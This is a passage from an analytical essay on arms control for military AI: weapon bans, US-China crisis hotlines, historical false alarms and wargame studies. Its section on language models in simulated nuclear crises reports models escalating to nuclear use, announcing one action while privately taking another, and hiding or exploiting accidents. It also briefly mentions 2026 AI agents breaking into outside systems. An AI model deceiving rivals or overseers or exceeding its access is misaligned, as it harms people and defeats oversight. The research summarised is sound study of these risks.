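Some communication and safety measures, however, do not require a conversation. Engineers can write conduct rules into a vessel's software before it sails, as the two navies in the strait did. Lamberth and Scharre suggest adding rules for how an armed autonomous vessel signals that it is about to escalate. Machine speed is therefore a strong objection to relying on hotlines but a weaker one to conduct rules, though these rules offer little protection once fleets start fighting.

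Limits on speed also carry risks. A ship under missile attack may have seconds to respond, and it could be sunk if a rule required an officer to approve each shot. The ICRC accepts defensive systems that fire without such approval, as long as a human supervises and can cancel the attack.

### The ban on blinding lasers

The main precedent for banning a weapon before armies have it is the 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. It forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if they have other combat functions.

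The protocol bans laser weapons based on their purpose and sets no power limit. Whether a laser damages an eye depends on distance and exposure as well as power, so any single limit might have banned harmless lasers or allowed harmful ones. A limit might also have gone out of date. Lamberth and Scharre think the wording let states avoid predicting how lasers would develop.

A ban that describes a specific technology can leave loopholes. Before the First World War, states outlawed poison gas released from projectiles, but Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915, which the wording technically allowed.

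According to CNAS, the ban on blinding lasers succeeded partly because it still lets armies use "dazzlers", which blind a person temporarily and so have a similar effect in battle. The ICRC emphasises that nobody had fielded blinding lasers when the ban was agreed, so every state could comply without removing anything from its forces. It sees the same pattern in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which renounced certain exploding bullets before armies had used them in battle.

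The ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons also defines them by purpose. It would cover any system designed or used so that a person's presence, proximity or touch can trigger it, and any system whose target profile represents people. It does not mention computing power or how intelligent the software is. Autonomous weapons against vehicles would remain legal, as anti-vehicle mines did after the ban on anti-personnel mines.

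States restricted the use of land mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, requiring fencing, monitoring and limits on how long a mine stayed active. Most states were still not satisfied, and in 1997 they banned anti-personnel mines.

The comparison with blinding lasers is weak in ways that support relying on communication instead of limits. Blinding lasers were easy to give up, and CNAS finds that many successful bans concern weapons that were not especially effective. A drone that can find infantry without a radio link may be much harder to give up, because it has no link for an enemy to jam. It is also harder to tell what such a drone is meant to attack, because the same machine could store target profiles for both trucks and people.

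Limits on autonomous weapons would also no longer come early. The ICRC itself calls the deployment of increasingly autonomous weapons "a fact of contemporary conflicts". Limits on weapons that target people could more plausibly be called early, since armed forces still typically use autonomy against objects. If weapons that target people become common, landmines will be a better guide than the laser ban.

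### When limits succeed

Lamberth and Scharre judge whether a limit is likely to last by its desirability (whether states want it) and its feasibility (whether states could keep it).

The desirability of banning a weapon depends on its military value relative to its perceived horror. A weapon may seem horrible because it causes needless suffering or cannot be used without harming civilians, or because it threatens to upset the political order or start a war. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but the states that have them value them too highly to give them up. Most states have renounced chemical weapons, even though the threat of gas alone forces an enemy to fight in masks. A weapon with some military value can therefore still be banned if states find it horrible enough.

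Feasibility depends on four conditions:

- **Clarity.** States must know what they have agreed to avoid. "No gas" is easier to follow than permission to use gas in some circumstances.
- **Ability to comply.** A state must be able to keep its own forces within the rule. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint that both sides had shown towards cities collapsed.
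- **Ability to check.** Each state needs some way to see whether the others are complying, through inspectors or its own intelligence services.
- **Number of states.** An agreement that needs only two governments is easier to reach than one that needs fifty.

Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter little. States broke binding treaties on gas in the First World War, while an informal arrangement has had some success in limiting missile exports. Lamberth and Scharre think fear of retaliation in kind does more than legal status to make states comply. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. This evidence counts against the view of campaigners who treat anything short of a binding treaty as failure, although a written agreement helps states know what they expect of each other.

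A ban on all military AI, which Lamberth and Scharre call unworkable, fails the test on nearly every point. AI has high military value because it is useful for maintenance and supply as well as attack, and most of its uses do not horrify people. States do not agree on what counts as AI. Armies would struggle to comply because they buy ordinary software and vehicles that contain it. Inspectors could not find all of it, and almost every country would have to join. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots are not proposing such a ban, so its failure does not count against them.

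The case is much stronger for a ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Few prospects are more horrible than a machine starting a nuclear war. Giving AI this authority has little military value for a state whose missiles and leaders can survive a first strike, though it has more for a state that fears losing its leaders. The rule can be stated in one sentence. Governments should be able to comply because nuclear forces are under tight central control, and only nine states have nuclear weapons.

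The main weakness of limits on AI in nuclear command is verification. Lamberth and Scharre note that an adversary probably could not observe whether a state was complying. That problem would ruin many agreements, but it may do less damage here because a state would gain so little by cheating. If one state secretly automated its nuclear launches, its rival would be in more danger but would gain nothing by doing the same. The cheating state would not gain much either, because an automatic launch system deters only adversaries who know about it.

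Advocates of communication have little reason to object to this ban. Horowitz and Scharre included the same promise in their list of confidence-building measures, and without inspection the ban would work much like a public declaration. Agreeing on what counts as authority would be harder. A rule that a human must give the order would allow software that detects an attack, recommends a response and gives an officer two minutes to confirm it, even though such a system would put the officer under pressure to trust the machine.

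## The case against relying on communication with a rival

People who want limits on weapons complain that communication measures do too little. Other critics think these measures can do harm, or that a rival will agree to them and then ignore them. They doubt that rivals have the common interest that Schelling thought such bargains required. These critics include both Americans and Chinese, and have mostly argued about ships and aircraft that meet off the Chinese coast. Their arguments also apply to the rules that Horowitz and Scharre proposed for autonomous vessels.

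### An American case against rules at sea

By 2012, several admirals and academics wanted the United States to offer China a naval agreement like the one it made with the Soviet Union in 1972. Pedrozo (2012) argued against the idea in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. He was a retired navy captain who had worked at the Pentagon during talks on an earlier maritime agreement with China. He conceded that a new agreement could in theory reduce miscalculation when forces met unexpectedly.

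His most practical objection is that the agreement would cover the wrong ships. It would apply to the armed forces, but by his account two Chinese civilian agencies, one for oceanography and one for fisheries, were behind most of the interference with American ships and aircraft between 2005 and 2009. Private boats then joined in. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels obstructed the USNS Impeccable, an American surveillance ship. One belonged to the navy, but two cargo ships tried to snag the Impeccable's towed cable, then stopped directly in front of the ship, forcing it to make an emergency stop. An agreement on autonomous vessels could have the same gap if it covered only armed forces, because a state could send out the same drone under its coast guard or a research institute.

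Pedrozo also thought the necessary rules already existed. Ships of all countries have to follow the international collision regulations, which were not yet in force when Washington and Moscow made their agreement. Navies in the western Pacific had also written a code for unexpected encounters, under which captains should keep a safe distance and not simulate attacks. Pedrozo said this code worked, but that China broke the collision regulations and would probably ignore another agreement. If he is right about China, the existing rules are not enough to keep ships safe, and new ones might not be either.

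The two governments also disagreed about the law. A coastal state controls the fish, oil and other resources within 200 nautical miles of its shore, its exclusive economic zone. China claimed that it could also restrict foreign military activity there, which the United States denied. The Soviet Union, whose navy operated worldwide, had mostly shared the American view of free navigation. Pedrozo thought even opening talks was a risk, because he expected China to use any negotiation to demand minimum distances, then fewer surveillance flights, and finally none.

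Pedrozo also objected that an agreement would treat China's navy as the equal of the American one, which might win the Chinese navy a larger share of its country's defence budget, and that it would define the relationship as a cold war. Some of his case is out of date, though the problem of civilian boats remains. He counted eleven American aircraft carriers and no Chinese ones, and China has since built several. The legal dispute has also narrowed, according to International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022). China's own navy now operates in other countries' exclusive economic zones, and Chinese experts increasingly object to American surveillance on security and political grounds instead of legal ones.

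American sceptics have made a related argument against hotlines. Pacific Forum (2022) warned that another hotline with Beijing would give Washington "false hope" because, it argued, Beijing uses hotlines to manipulate crises.

### What Chinese critics object to

Chinese officials usually reply that the danger comes from the American presence. When a questioner at a conference in Singapore in June 2023 raised China's provocative behaviour, the defence minister, Li Shangfu, asked why foreign warships and warplanes were always circling near China, as Foreign Affairs (2023) reported. That March, the foreign minister, Qin Gang, had said that if the United States kept to its course, "no amount of guardrails can prevent derailment", according to BusinessLIVE's *China warns US is on track for conflict over ‘suppression and containment’* (2023). A Chinese military commentator wrote in Global Times'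 *Bottom line must be respected despite of hotlines* (2021) that hotlines can prevent miscalculation but cannot stop the United States from deliberately preparing for a conflict. The commentator still wanted a practical channel between the two militaries.

Other Chinese critics go further and say crisis channels help the patrols continue. International Crisis Group interviewed anonymous Chinese experts, most of them current or former members of government or military think tanks. One said, "Don't come, and then it will be safe." Others said the existing arrangements "provide safety" for American operations near China but do less for Chinese forces, which seldom operate near the United States. They also worried that very clear commitments might make American crews less restrained.

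The title of Freeman and McFarland's *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026) sums up this view, in which hotlines embolden a reckless state as seat belts embolden a speeding driver. The phrase is theirs, not a Chinese official's. Singapore's defence minister, Ng Eng Hen, argued in favour of voluntary rules for encounters by likening them to seat belts, which protect people incompletely (quoted in South China Morning Post, *Non-binding deals to avoid clashes in air and at sea*).

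Another Chinese objection is that openness favours the stronger side. Michael Green, a former White House adviser on Asia, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that China's military considers transparency a disadvantage. Freeman and McFarland cite two Chinese scholars. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were militarily balanced, whereas China is weaker than the United States and so cannot be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says Beijing puts its ability to retaliate ahead of reassuring others and stays highly secretive. Secrecy is reasonable for a state with a small nuclear force, which may survive a first strike only if the enemy does not know where it is. A state that believed its military AI was less reliable than its rival's might refuse to discuss test results for a similar reason.

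But Chinese opinion is divided. In *Safety Valve Needed for Crisis Management*, Zhang (2025), writing from a Chinese foreign policy institute, says both countries should improve their crisis mechanisms.

### Danger as a deterrent

The complaint about seat belts describes moral hazard, in which people take more risks because they are protected from the consequences. Washington weighs what it gains from a patrol against the chance of a collision and its consequences. A conduct rule makes a collision less likely, and a hotline makes the consequences easier to contain. Either one makes patrols less risky, so Washington may send more of them. China may therefore prefer to keep patrols dangerous if it wants fewer of them.

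Suppose, for illustration, that the United States flies 1,000 patrols a year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, which means one collision every ten years on average. A new rule halves the chance, and the United States responds by flying 1,200 patrols a year. There is now a collision about every seventeen years. Collisions would become more frequent than before the rule only if the number of patrols more than doubled. But China may still consider itself worse off, because it objects to the patrols and there are now 200 more of them a year.

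The argument can therefore explain why a sensible government would reject a measure that prevents accidents, but it does not show that such measures make war more likely. The explanation also holds only if danger deters the patrols. If the United States would fly the same number anyway, China gains nothing by keeping them dangerous and still shares the risk of an accident.

The same argument can be made about China. The Lowy Institute's *Shifting waters*, written while China was building artificial islands in the South China Sea, observed that Chinese ships were taking fewer risks and that Beijing had begun to promote confidence-building measures it had once rejected. It concluded that China was using safer encounters to strengthen its position at less risk, leaving the United States and its partners to decide whether to escalate. On this view, calm benefits any state that is changing the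 situation in its favour.

A government that badly wants a channel also gives its rival a chance to demand concessions in return for talking. According to an article in Foreign Affairs, Beijing treats silence as leverage because it knows that silence makes American commanders uneasy. In 2023, China demanded that Washington lift its sanctions on Li Shangfu, the Chinese defence minister, before he would meet the American defence secretary. President Biden said his administration was considering it, but the State Department then took this back, and China refused the meeting.

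### The record from 1998 to 2023

In 1998 the United States and China set up a telephone link between their presidents and signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provides for yearly talks about safety at sea and in the air. In *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement*, published in Eurasia Review, Mark Valencia, who favours stronger rules, calls it little more than an agreement "to talk about talking".

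The 1998 agreement between China and the United States did not prevent the worst incident so far. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided about seventy miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island without permission. China held the crew for eleven days. Both governments took public positions before they knew all the facts, which made it harder to compromise in private. They settled the matter through ordinary diplomacy, with an American letter that said "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing but did not apologise for the collision. The special meeting under the agreement took place in September, five months after the crew had gone home.

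The two defence ministries added a telephone link of their own in 2008. In 2014 they agreed to notify each other of major military activities and to follow rules of behaviour when ships meet. They extended the rules to aircraft in 2015. The rules are voluntary and vague about what counts as a safe distance. Aircraft should follow some of the procedures only "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". Experts on both sides agree that the rules for ships do not apply in territorial seas, within twelve nautical miles of land. This excludes some of the most dangerous encounters, because the two governments disagree about where China has a territorial sea. In September 2018 a Chinese warship came within 41 metres of an American destroyer near a reef that China had built up.

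Valencia points out that the ships in such encounters come close deliberately, to send a message. Admiral Samuel Paparo, now the American commander in the Pacific, has said he believes Chinese crews had orders to be more aggressive. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute quotes him but also gives possible causes that a better agreement might address. The Soviet and American navies discussed violations in private, and a Soviet admiral once admitted that one of his pilots was at fault. Chinese and American commanders are now more likely to learn of an incident from social media, where admitting a mistake is much harder. The 1972 agreement also committed both governments as a whole, whereas China's leaders can order the defence ministry to break off the arrangements it has made.

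Hotlines have an uneven record. The table draws mainly on Freeman and McFarland, with Green's recollection of 2001.

| Crisis | What happened when Washington tried to communicate |
|---|---|
| Accidental American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
| EP-3 collision, 2001 | The foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador; President Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang without success |
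| Chinese seizure of an American underwater drone, 2016 | The Chinese ship acknowledged radio messages asking for the drone's return, then ignored them |
| Chinese fears of an American attack, autumn 2020 | The top American general, Mark Milley, reached his Chinese counterpart and reassured him |
| House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Milley and the defence secretary could not reach their counterparts |
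| Downing of a Chinese balloon, February 2023 | The defence minister refused the call; his ministry said Washington had not created the "proper atmosphere" |

This record supports the sceptics' warning that Washington cannot count on an answer. It gives less support to the claim that communication encourages patrols. International Crisis Group counts 41 defence visits, communications and exchanges between the United States and China in 2014, and fewer than twenty a year under the first Trump administration, which also sent more American forces into the area. If communication encouraged patrols, they should have decreased as contact declined, although worsening relations probably caused both the drop in contact and the increase in forces. Dangerous flying did not stop the patrols either. The US Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing published a 2023 Pentagon count of nearly 300 risky Chinese intercepts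 of American, allied and partner aircraft in two years. American aircraft were still flying patrols then, though they might have flown more without the intercepts.

### The return of military talks

China suspended its maritime talks with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. President Xi agreed in November 2023 to reopen the military channels, and the maritime talks resumed in April 2024. They have taken place twice a year since then, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In autumn 2025 the US and Chinese defence chiefs agreed to set up more channels. Freeman and McFarland dismissed the announcement as a ritual that was unlikely to have any practical effect.

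Even so, contacts between the US and China increased in 2026. Officers held maritime talks in Hawaii in May. Around the start of September, Paparo met General Yang Zhibin, whose command covers the Taiwan Strait, at a conference in Canada. Later in September, China's foreign ministry said the two countries would speed up work on a memorandum about crisis communication, and a working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reported that the Pentagon gave no details of specific agreements. The year's second round of maritime talks ended in Shanghai on 20 November, a day after Xi and President Trump met in Shenzhen (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)).

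Chinese commentary has changed too. In *Taiwan region must understand signals from the China-US theater commanders' meeting*, Hai (2026) writes that "communication is not compromise, much less a concession", which is nearly the opposite of the old complaint. But the Chinese navy's statement on the Hawaii talks, in Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026), praised communication while repeating the usual opposition to close-in reconnaissance. Events so far in 2026 fit the first half of a pattern described by Freeman and McFarland, in which China negotiates about channels when it wants to repair relations and stops using them in a crisis.

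### Why China answers some calls

Supporters of hotlines can reply that a channel refused in one crisis may be useful in the next, and their best example is from 2020. That summer a rumour spread in Beijing that Trump would attack Chinese outposts in the South China Sea to help his re-election. Chinese forces held large exercises and raised their readiness, and a former American defence official told International Crisis Group that by mid-October Chinese anxieties "had gone off the rails". Retired officers and scholars passed China's worries to the Pentagon through unofficial talks, and American officials told their Chinese counterparts directly that no attack was coming. At the end of October a Chinese defence spokesperson said publicly that the United States did not intend to create a military crisis. But less than three years later, China refused a call on the same defence link.

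Foreign Affairs suggests that the difference arose from how likely China thought war was. In 2020 it feared an American attack. In 2023 it thought war unlikely because the United States was busy with Ukraine, so it saw more to gain from keeping Washington nervous. If that is right, the hotline is most likely to work when Beijing already believes war is close. That would be valuable, but an accident between two drones could happen when Beijing feels safe, and its leaders might then not answer the hotline while the crisis grew.

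China's silence may also have a less calculated cause. Freeman and McFarland explain that Chinese officials avoid talking to Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. An official who spoke sooner could face charges of foreign influence. If so, the same channel could work in the next crisis, provided Beijing had time to respond or less was required of the official who answers.

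China's dealings with other countries could help show which of the two explanations is better. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* describes Chinese hotlines with Indian forces along the disputed border, where clashes have been frequent. If Chinese officers answer Indian calls promptly during a clash, fear of acting without orders cannot be the main reason they don't answer Americans. If they also keep the Indians waiting for days, that fear is the better explanation.

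Testing the claim that communication channels encourage patrols requires monthly counts of American patrols before, during and after the suspension of talks. If the claim is true, patrols should have fallen while talks were suspended and risen again after April 2024. Analysts would have to allow for other events that affect patrols, such as elections in Taiwan and wars elsewhere that draw American ships away.

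Changing the hotline itself could also help explain Beijing's silence. Freeman and McFarland support the risk researcher Christian Ruhl's idea for a text line on which the receiving side can confirm that it has read a message without having to reply. A junior Chinese officer could send that confirmation without committing anyone to anything. If confirmations arrived during a crisis, that would suggest that the old telephone link had required too much of the person at the other end. If none arrived, it would be more likely that Beijing was choosing silence. The two governments could build the same feature into the channel for AI incidents that they announced in September 2026. Confirmations would not be enough on their own, since the crew of the Chinese ship in 2016 confirmed the American messages and still kept the drone.

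## Whether the danger comes from accidents or from the weapons themselves

Exchanging and confirming messages with a rival can prevent a war only if someone was about to start it by mistake. Supporters of communication measures assume that wars involving AI could easily start that way. There is some evidence for this, but less than their confidence suggests.

The word "accident" is too broad here. A system can malfunction, doing something its owner did not want. A rival can misread what the owner intended, even if nothing malfunctioned. Or a system can work as ordered, in which case the danger comes from the order or the weapon itself. One crisis may involve all three. For example, a drone fires because of a software fault, the other side mistakes the shot for a deliberate attack, and its own weapons retaliate as ordered.

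### A false alarm and two shoot-downs

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The sensors had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, reported the warning as a malfunction, and later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing.

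The hotline was twenty years old by then, but it would have helped little. An American president would have denied attacking either way, and Moscow would have had minutes to decide whether to believe him. Advance notice of missile launches would have been useless because there was no launch to explain. Rules for encounters between forces would not have applied, since no forces had met. The fault was technical, and testing the satellites against reflected sunlight might have prevented the false alarm. Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree would have contained it.

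The effect of a limit on weapons is harder to judge. A ban on automatic launch would have protected the human judgment that prevented disaster, but Moscow had not removed the person who could disbelieve the screen. Fewer weapons suited to a first strike would have eased the pressure to act quickly. But Petrov's reasoning depended on the size of the American arsenal. If the United States had owned fifty land-based missiles instead of more than a thousand, the five missiles on his screen might have looked like a plausible attack.

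The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies whatever its radar detects. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft on their own side. On 23 March one hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The computer had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars. The plane's identification signal had not registered, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad. On 24 March an American F-16 pilot, warned that a radar had locked on to him, fired at it and hit a Patriot battery. On 2 April another battery mistook an American Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot.

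Rivals are unlikely ever to communicate as well as these allies were supposed to, with their common command, agreed flight procedures and coded signals to identify friendly aircraft. A rule that a human must approve every launch would not have saved the Tornado, because soldiers did approve that launch, relying on the computer's information. Narrower criteria, reliable identification equipment and training in how to recognise false alarms might have saved it. A ban on Patriots would have saved it, but would also have left troops exposed to Iraqi missiles. Even the Red Cross proposals would allow a supervised defence of this kind.

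The malfunction killed three airmen but did not cause a crisis between governments, because Britain never suspected the United States of attacking it. If a rival's battery had shot down the Tornado, the British government would have had to ask whether somebody had ordered it. A hotline could have been useful at that point, after the missile had hit.

### Losing a machine and losing a crew

Governments may also react more calmly to incidents with uncrewed systems than the accident argument assumes. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team learned that a fictional country had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. For four teams the aircraft was a Predator drone, and for three it was a crewed plane whose four crew members had died. The scenario was otherwise identical, and every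 team had thirty minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander.

All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and two of them also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. None of the teams that lost a drone recommended strikes, preferring diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. They joked about the loss, and one officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers, who also favoured a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane. This held even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths do not explain the whole difference.

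Two real incidents fit this pattern. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

Seven teams are too few for statistics, and the players were American military planners, not elected leaders from several countries. A bigger gap is that the games do not show how a government would react if a rival's autonomous weapon killed some of its sailors and the rival blamed a malfunction. Every team knew that Katunia had fired on purpose, and the aircraft it shot down was a remotely piloted machine that had harmed nobody.

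Restraint over lost drones may also invite attacks on them. Lin-Greenberg reports a separate wargame in which players were more willing to shoot down drones when they expected no retaliation. In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), he argues that drones make clashes more frequent but each clash less likely to escalate. If so, negotiators should worry less about a collision between two drones than about an encounter between a drone and a crewed ship.

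### Autonomous forces in a wargame

The best-known experimental support for the fear that machines will act too fast for humans to control is a wargame in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Its players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong, Yurchak, Button and their colleagues, who wrote the study, attribute the escalation to speed, not to a fault. Every system involved might therefore have passed test and evaluation, since each could work as intended and still help to start a fight.

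The players also switched their systems to different autonomous settings to show resolve, as a government might put its forces on alert. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. Consistent with Lin-Greenberg's results, it also found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, because a government that risks only a machine shows less commitment.

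A single exploratory game can show that something is possible but not how likely it is. RAND recommended playing more scenarios and suggested studying past cases in which autonomous systems hit friendly or civilian targets.

### Language models in simulated crises

Newer experiments replace the human players with language models. In 2023 the US Defense Department was reportedly testing five such models for planning in a simulated conflict. Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues worried in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) that officers might come to approve a model's proposals with little thought, which would leave the model in charge in practice. In their wargames between invented nations, most models escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases the arms races between them ended in nuclear use, according to a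 summary by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Another team, led by Max Lamparth, gave a crisis between the United States and China to both models and national security experts, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. The models tested are now obsolete, so both studies are mainly of historical interest.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three later models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and privately chose an actual one, which could be different. The 30 options ran from surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. To simulate accidents, Payne gave every nuclear-level action, even a threat, a 5 to 15 percent chance of being replaced with something more extreme. Only the side responsible knew that the escalation was accidental.

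The table gives the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or beyond | Strategic nuclear threat or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column contains three cases of all-out war. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but the accident rule twice changed its move to all-out war, once from a final nuclear warning and once from a campaign of tactical strikes. Two of the three catastrophes were therefore accidents, which seems to support the premise behind communication measures. But in one of those two, GPT-5.2 had already ordered several nuclear strikes. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the tournament's games, and although accidents may account for some of that use, most of the danger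 came from the models' choices. Payne picked the accident rate, and it is not an estimate of how often real systems fail.

The rules of the game also encouraged those choices. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and territory decided the winner. In one scenario, players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. These rules may help explain why no model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the effect of deadlines is hard to isolate because they came with particular scenarios, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

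Jensen and colleagues got much milder answers by asking separate questions instead of running a contest. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of their answers, and most of these were threats. A version of Gemini chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent, and also most often chose not to escalate at all.

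The two results conflict less than they appear to. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If turns were independent, which they are not, a side with a 1.9 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about a quarter of games that long. The game's rewards and an opponent who was also escalating probably explain much of the remaining difference.

For arms control, the more useful finding may be that the models' advice was unstable. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. Some disagreement was expected, because Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options and ran the models at a setting that allows variation, but an officer who asked once would not see it. They also cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. This instability is close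 to a malfunction, because no military wants advice that depends on chance, the order of the options or the language of the reasoning. Testing can detect it, and the researchers recommend repeating questions, shuffling the answers and changing the countries. Rivals could adopt those steps as a common standard without revealing anything about their own systems.

These experiments don't show what a government would do in a crisis. Payne notes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, so the experiments are better evidence about the advice that officers might receive. The source of the models' aggression is also unclear. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From? We Don't Know. We Should Find Out*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute.

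### The accidents nobody admitted

Lin-Greenberg, RAND, Payne, and Jensen and colleagues did not compare the same crisis with and without a hotline, an advance notice or an incident report. In Lin-Greenberg's games, no team played the opposing country, Katunia, so it could not respond. Therefore, none of these studies directly tested by experiment the premise that communication would stop an accidental war involving AI.

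Payne came closest. There were 46 accidents across 18 of his 21 games. The side responsible learned privately that its action had been unintended, was prompted to consider telling its rival, and could make a public statement every turn. No model ever said that an accident had been unintended. Some tried to exploit the accident by letting the rival think they were reckless. The rivals treated accidents as deliberate and as evidence of the other side's character.

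Having a communication channel does not mean that anyone will use it to admit a fault. Governments have similar reasons to keep quiet, since an admission reveals that their weapons are unreliable. But they have more to lose than a model playing for territory in a game, and American officials did reassure China in 2020 when they thought it feared an attack.

Even if a player had admitted that its latest strike was a mistake, its rival might not have believed it, and earlier turns would have given the rival good reason not to. Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had announced in a little under three quarters of their turns, and Gemini did so in half. When Claude took actions in the middle of the scale, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time.

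Researchers could test this by simulating the same crisis three times, first with no communication channel, then with a voluntary channel, and finally with a system that automatically sends both sides a true report of every accident. If only the automatic reports reduced retaliation, states would do better to agree in advance on what their systems will disclose than to rely on leaders to be candid. If even those reports made no difference, the case for communication would be much weaker, at least for crises that AI models help manage.

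### What each danger calls for

Safety measures should be the first response to malfunctions. A state can take many of them alone and before any crisis, and they were the most likely remedy in both 1983 and 2003. But testers will not foresee everything. Few people would have thought of sunlight on clouds, and a system may pursue its assigned goal in ways nobody approved, as civilian AI agents did in 2026 when they broke into outside systems. A ban is better protection where a single failure would be intolerable, as with automatic nuclear launch.

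Communication measures and conduct rules are meant to reduce the danger of misreading. They matter most after a malfunction has killed people, and between governments that already suspect each other. The accidents in Payne's games suggest that an apology will not be enough, and that the side at fault also needs to offer evidence its rival can check, such as records from the system that fired. Conduct rules have the advantage that they can prevent an encounter from going wrong, and they do not depend on anyone admitting fault.

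If the danger comes from systems that work as ordered, limits are needed, for the humanitarian reasons the Red Cross gives. The escalation in RAND's wargame was partly this kind of danger. No one wanted it, but the systems were designed to act fast, so the remedy would be a rule on when forces may switch to autonomous settings, or a limit on what those settings allow.

The choice between a use limit and a capability limit then depends on how much one trusts governments to show restraint under pressure. GPT-5.2 was cautious until a deadline made defeat certain, and then it used nuclear weapons in every game. States are not language models, but they too have dropped rules when obeying them became too damaging, as with the rules on submarine warfare in the First World War. A government is most likely to break a promise not to use a weapon when it is about to lose. If it never built the weapon,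 it can't use it then, although a weapon that consists mostly of software may not take long to build.

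## Whether limits on military AI can be checked without exposing secrets

A state that promises not to build a weapon has to convince its rivals that it is keeping the promise. States have rarely agreed to let inspectors in, even though inspectors cost far less than an arms race and, with enough access, could find almost any missile or factory. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this by a trade-off between transparency and security. Access that lets a rival check a limit also shows the rival other things, such as the weak points of a base.

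### What a deal requires

Coe and Vaynman describe a game between two states that disagree over how to divide something valuable. The arming state can try to build a new weapon in secret, and the monitor wants to prevent that. In each round, the monitor either makes an offer or acts at some loss to itself, such as by attacking, imposing sanctions or matching the build-up. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still invest in the weapon, and the attempt succeeds with some probability. The monitor learns of a success at once, because the newly armed state wants better terms. If the attempt fails, the monitor may still detect it, and is more likely to if the arming state is open to monitoring.

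Without a deal, the arming state stays closed because the monitor could use what it saw if the two fought. Coe and Vaynman point out in their online appendix that the state has no need to hide the weapon programme itself, since the monitor expects it anyway.

In a deal, the monitor offers better terms and the arming state does not arm. Cheating must not pay, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Let m be the level of monitoring, from 0 to 1. Let p be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds, c its cost, G what the arming state gains from success, and S what a deal saves by avoiding conflict. Leaving aside the discount for delay, the requirement is:

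[p + m(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − c

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The bracketed term on the left is the chance that cheating is discovered, either because the attempt succeeds or because the monitor detects a failed one. If it is discovered, the arming state loses its reward for complying, which is worth at most S. A stronger temptation therefore requires a higher m.

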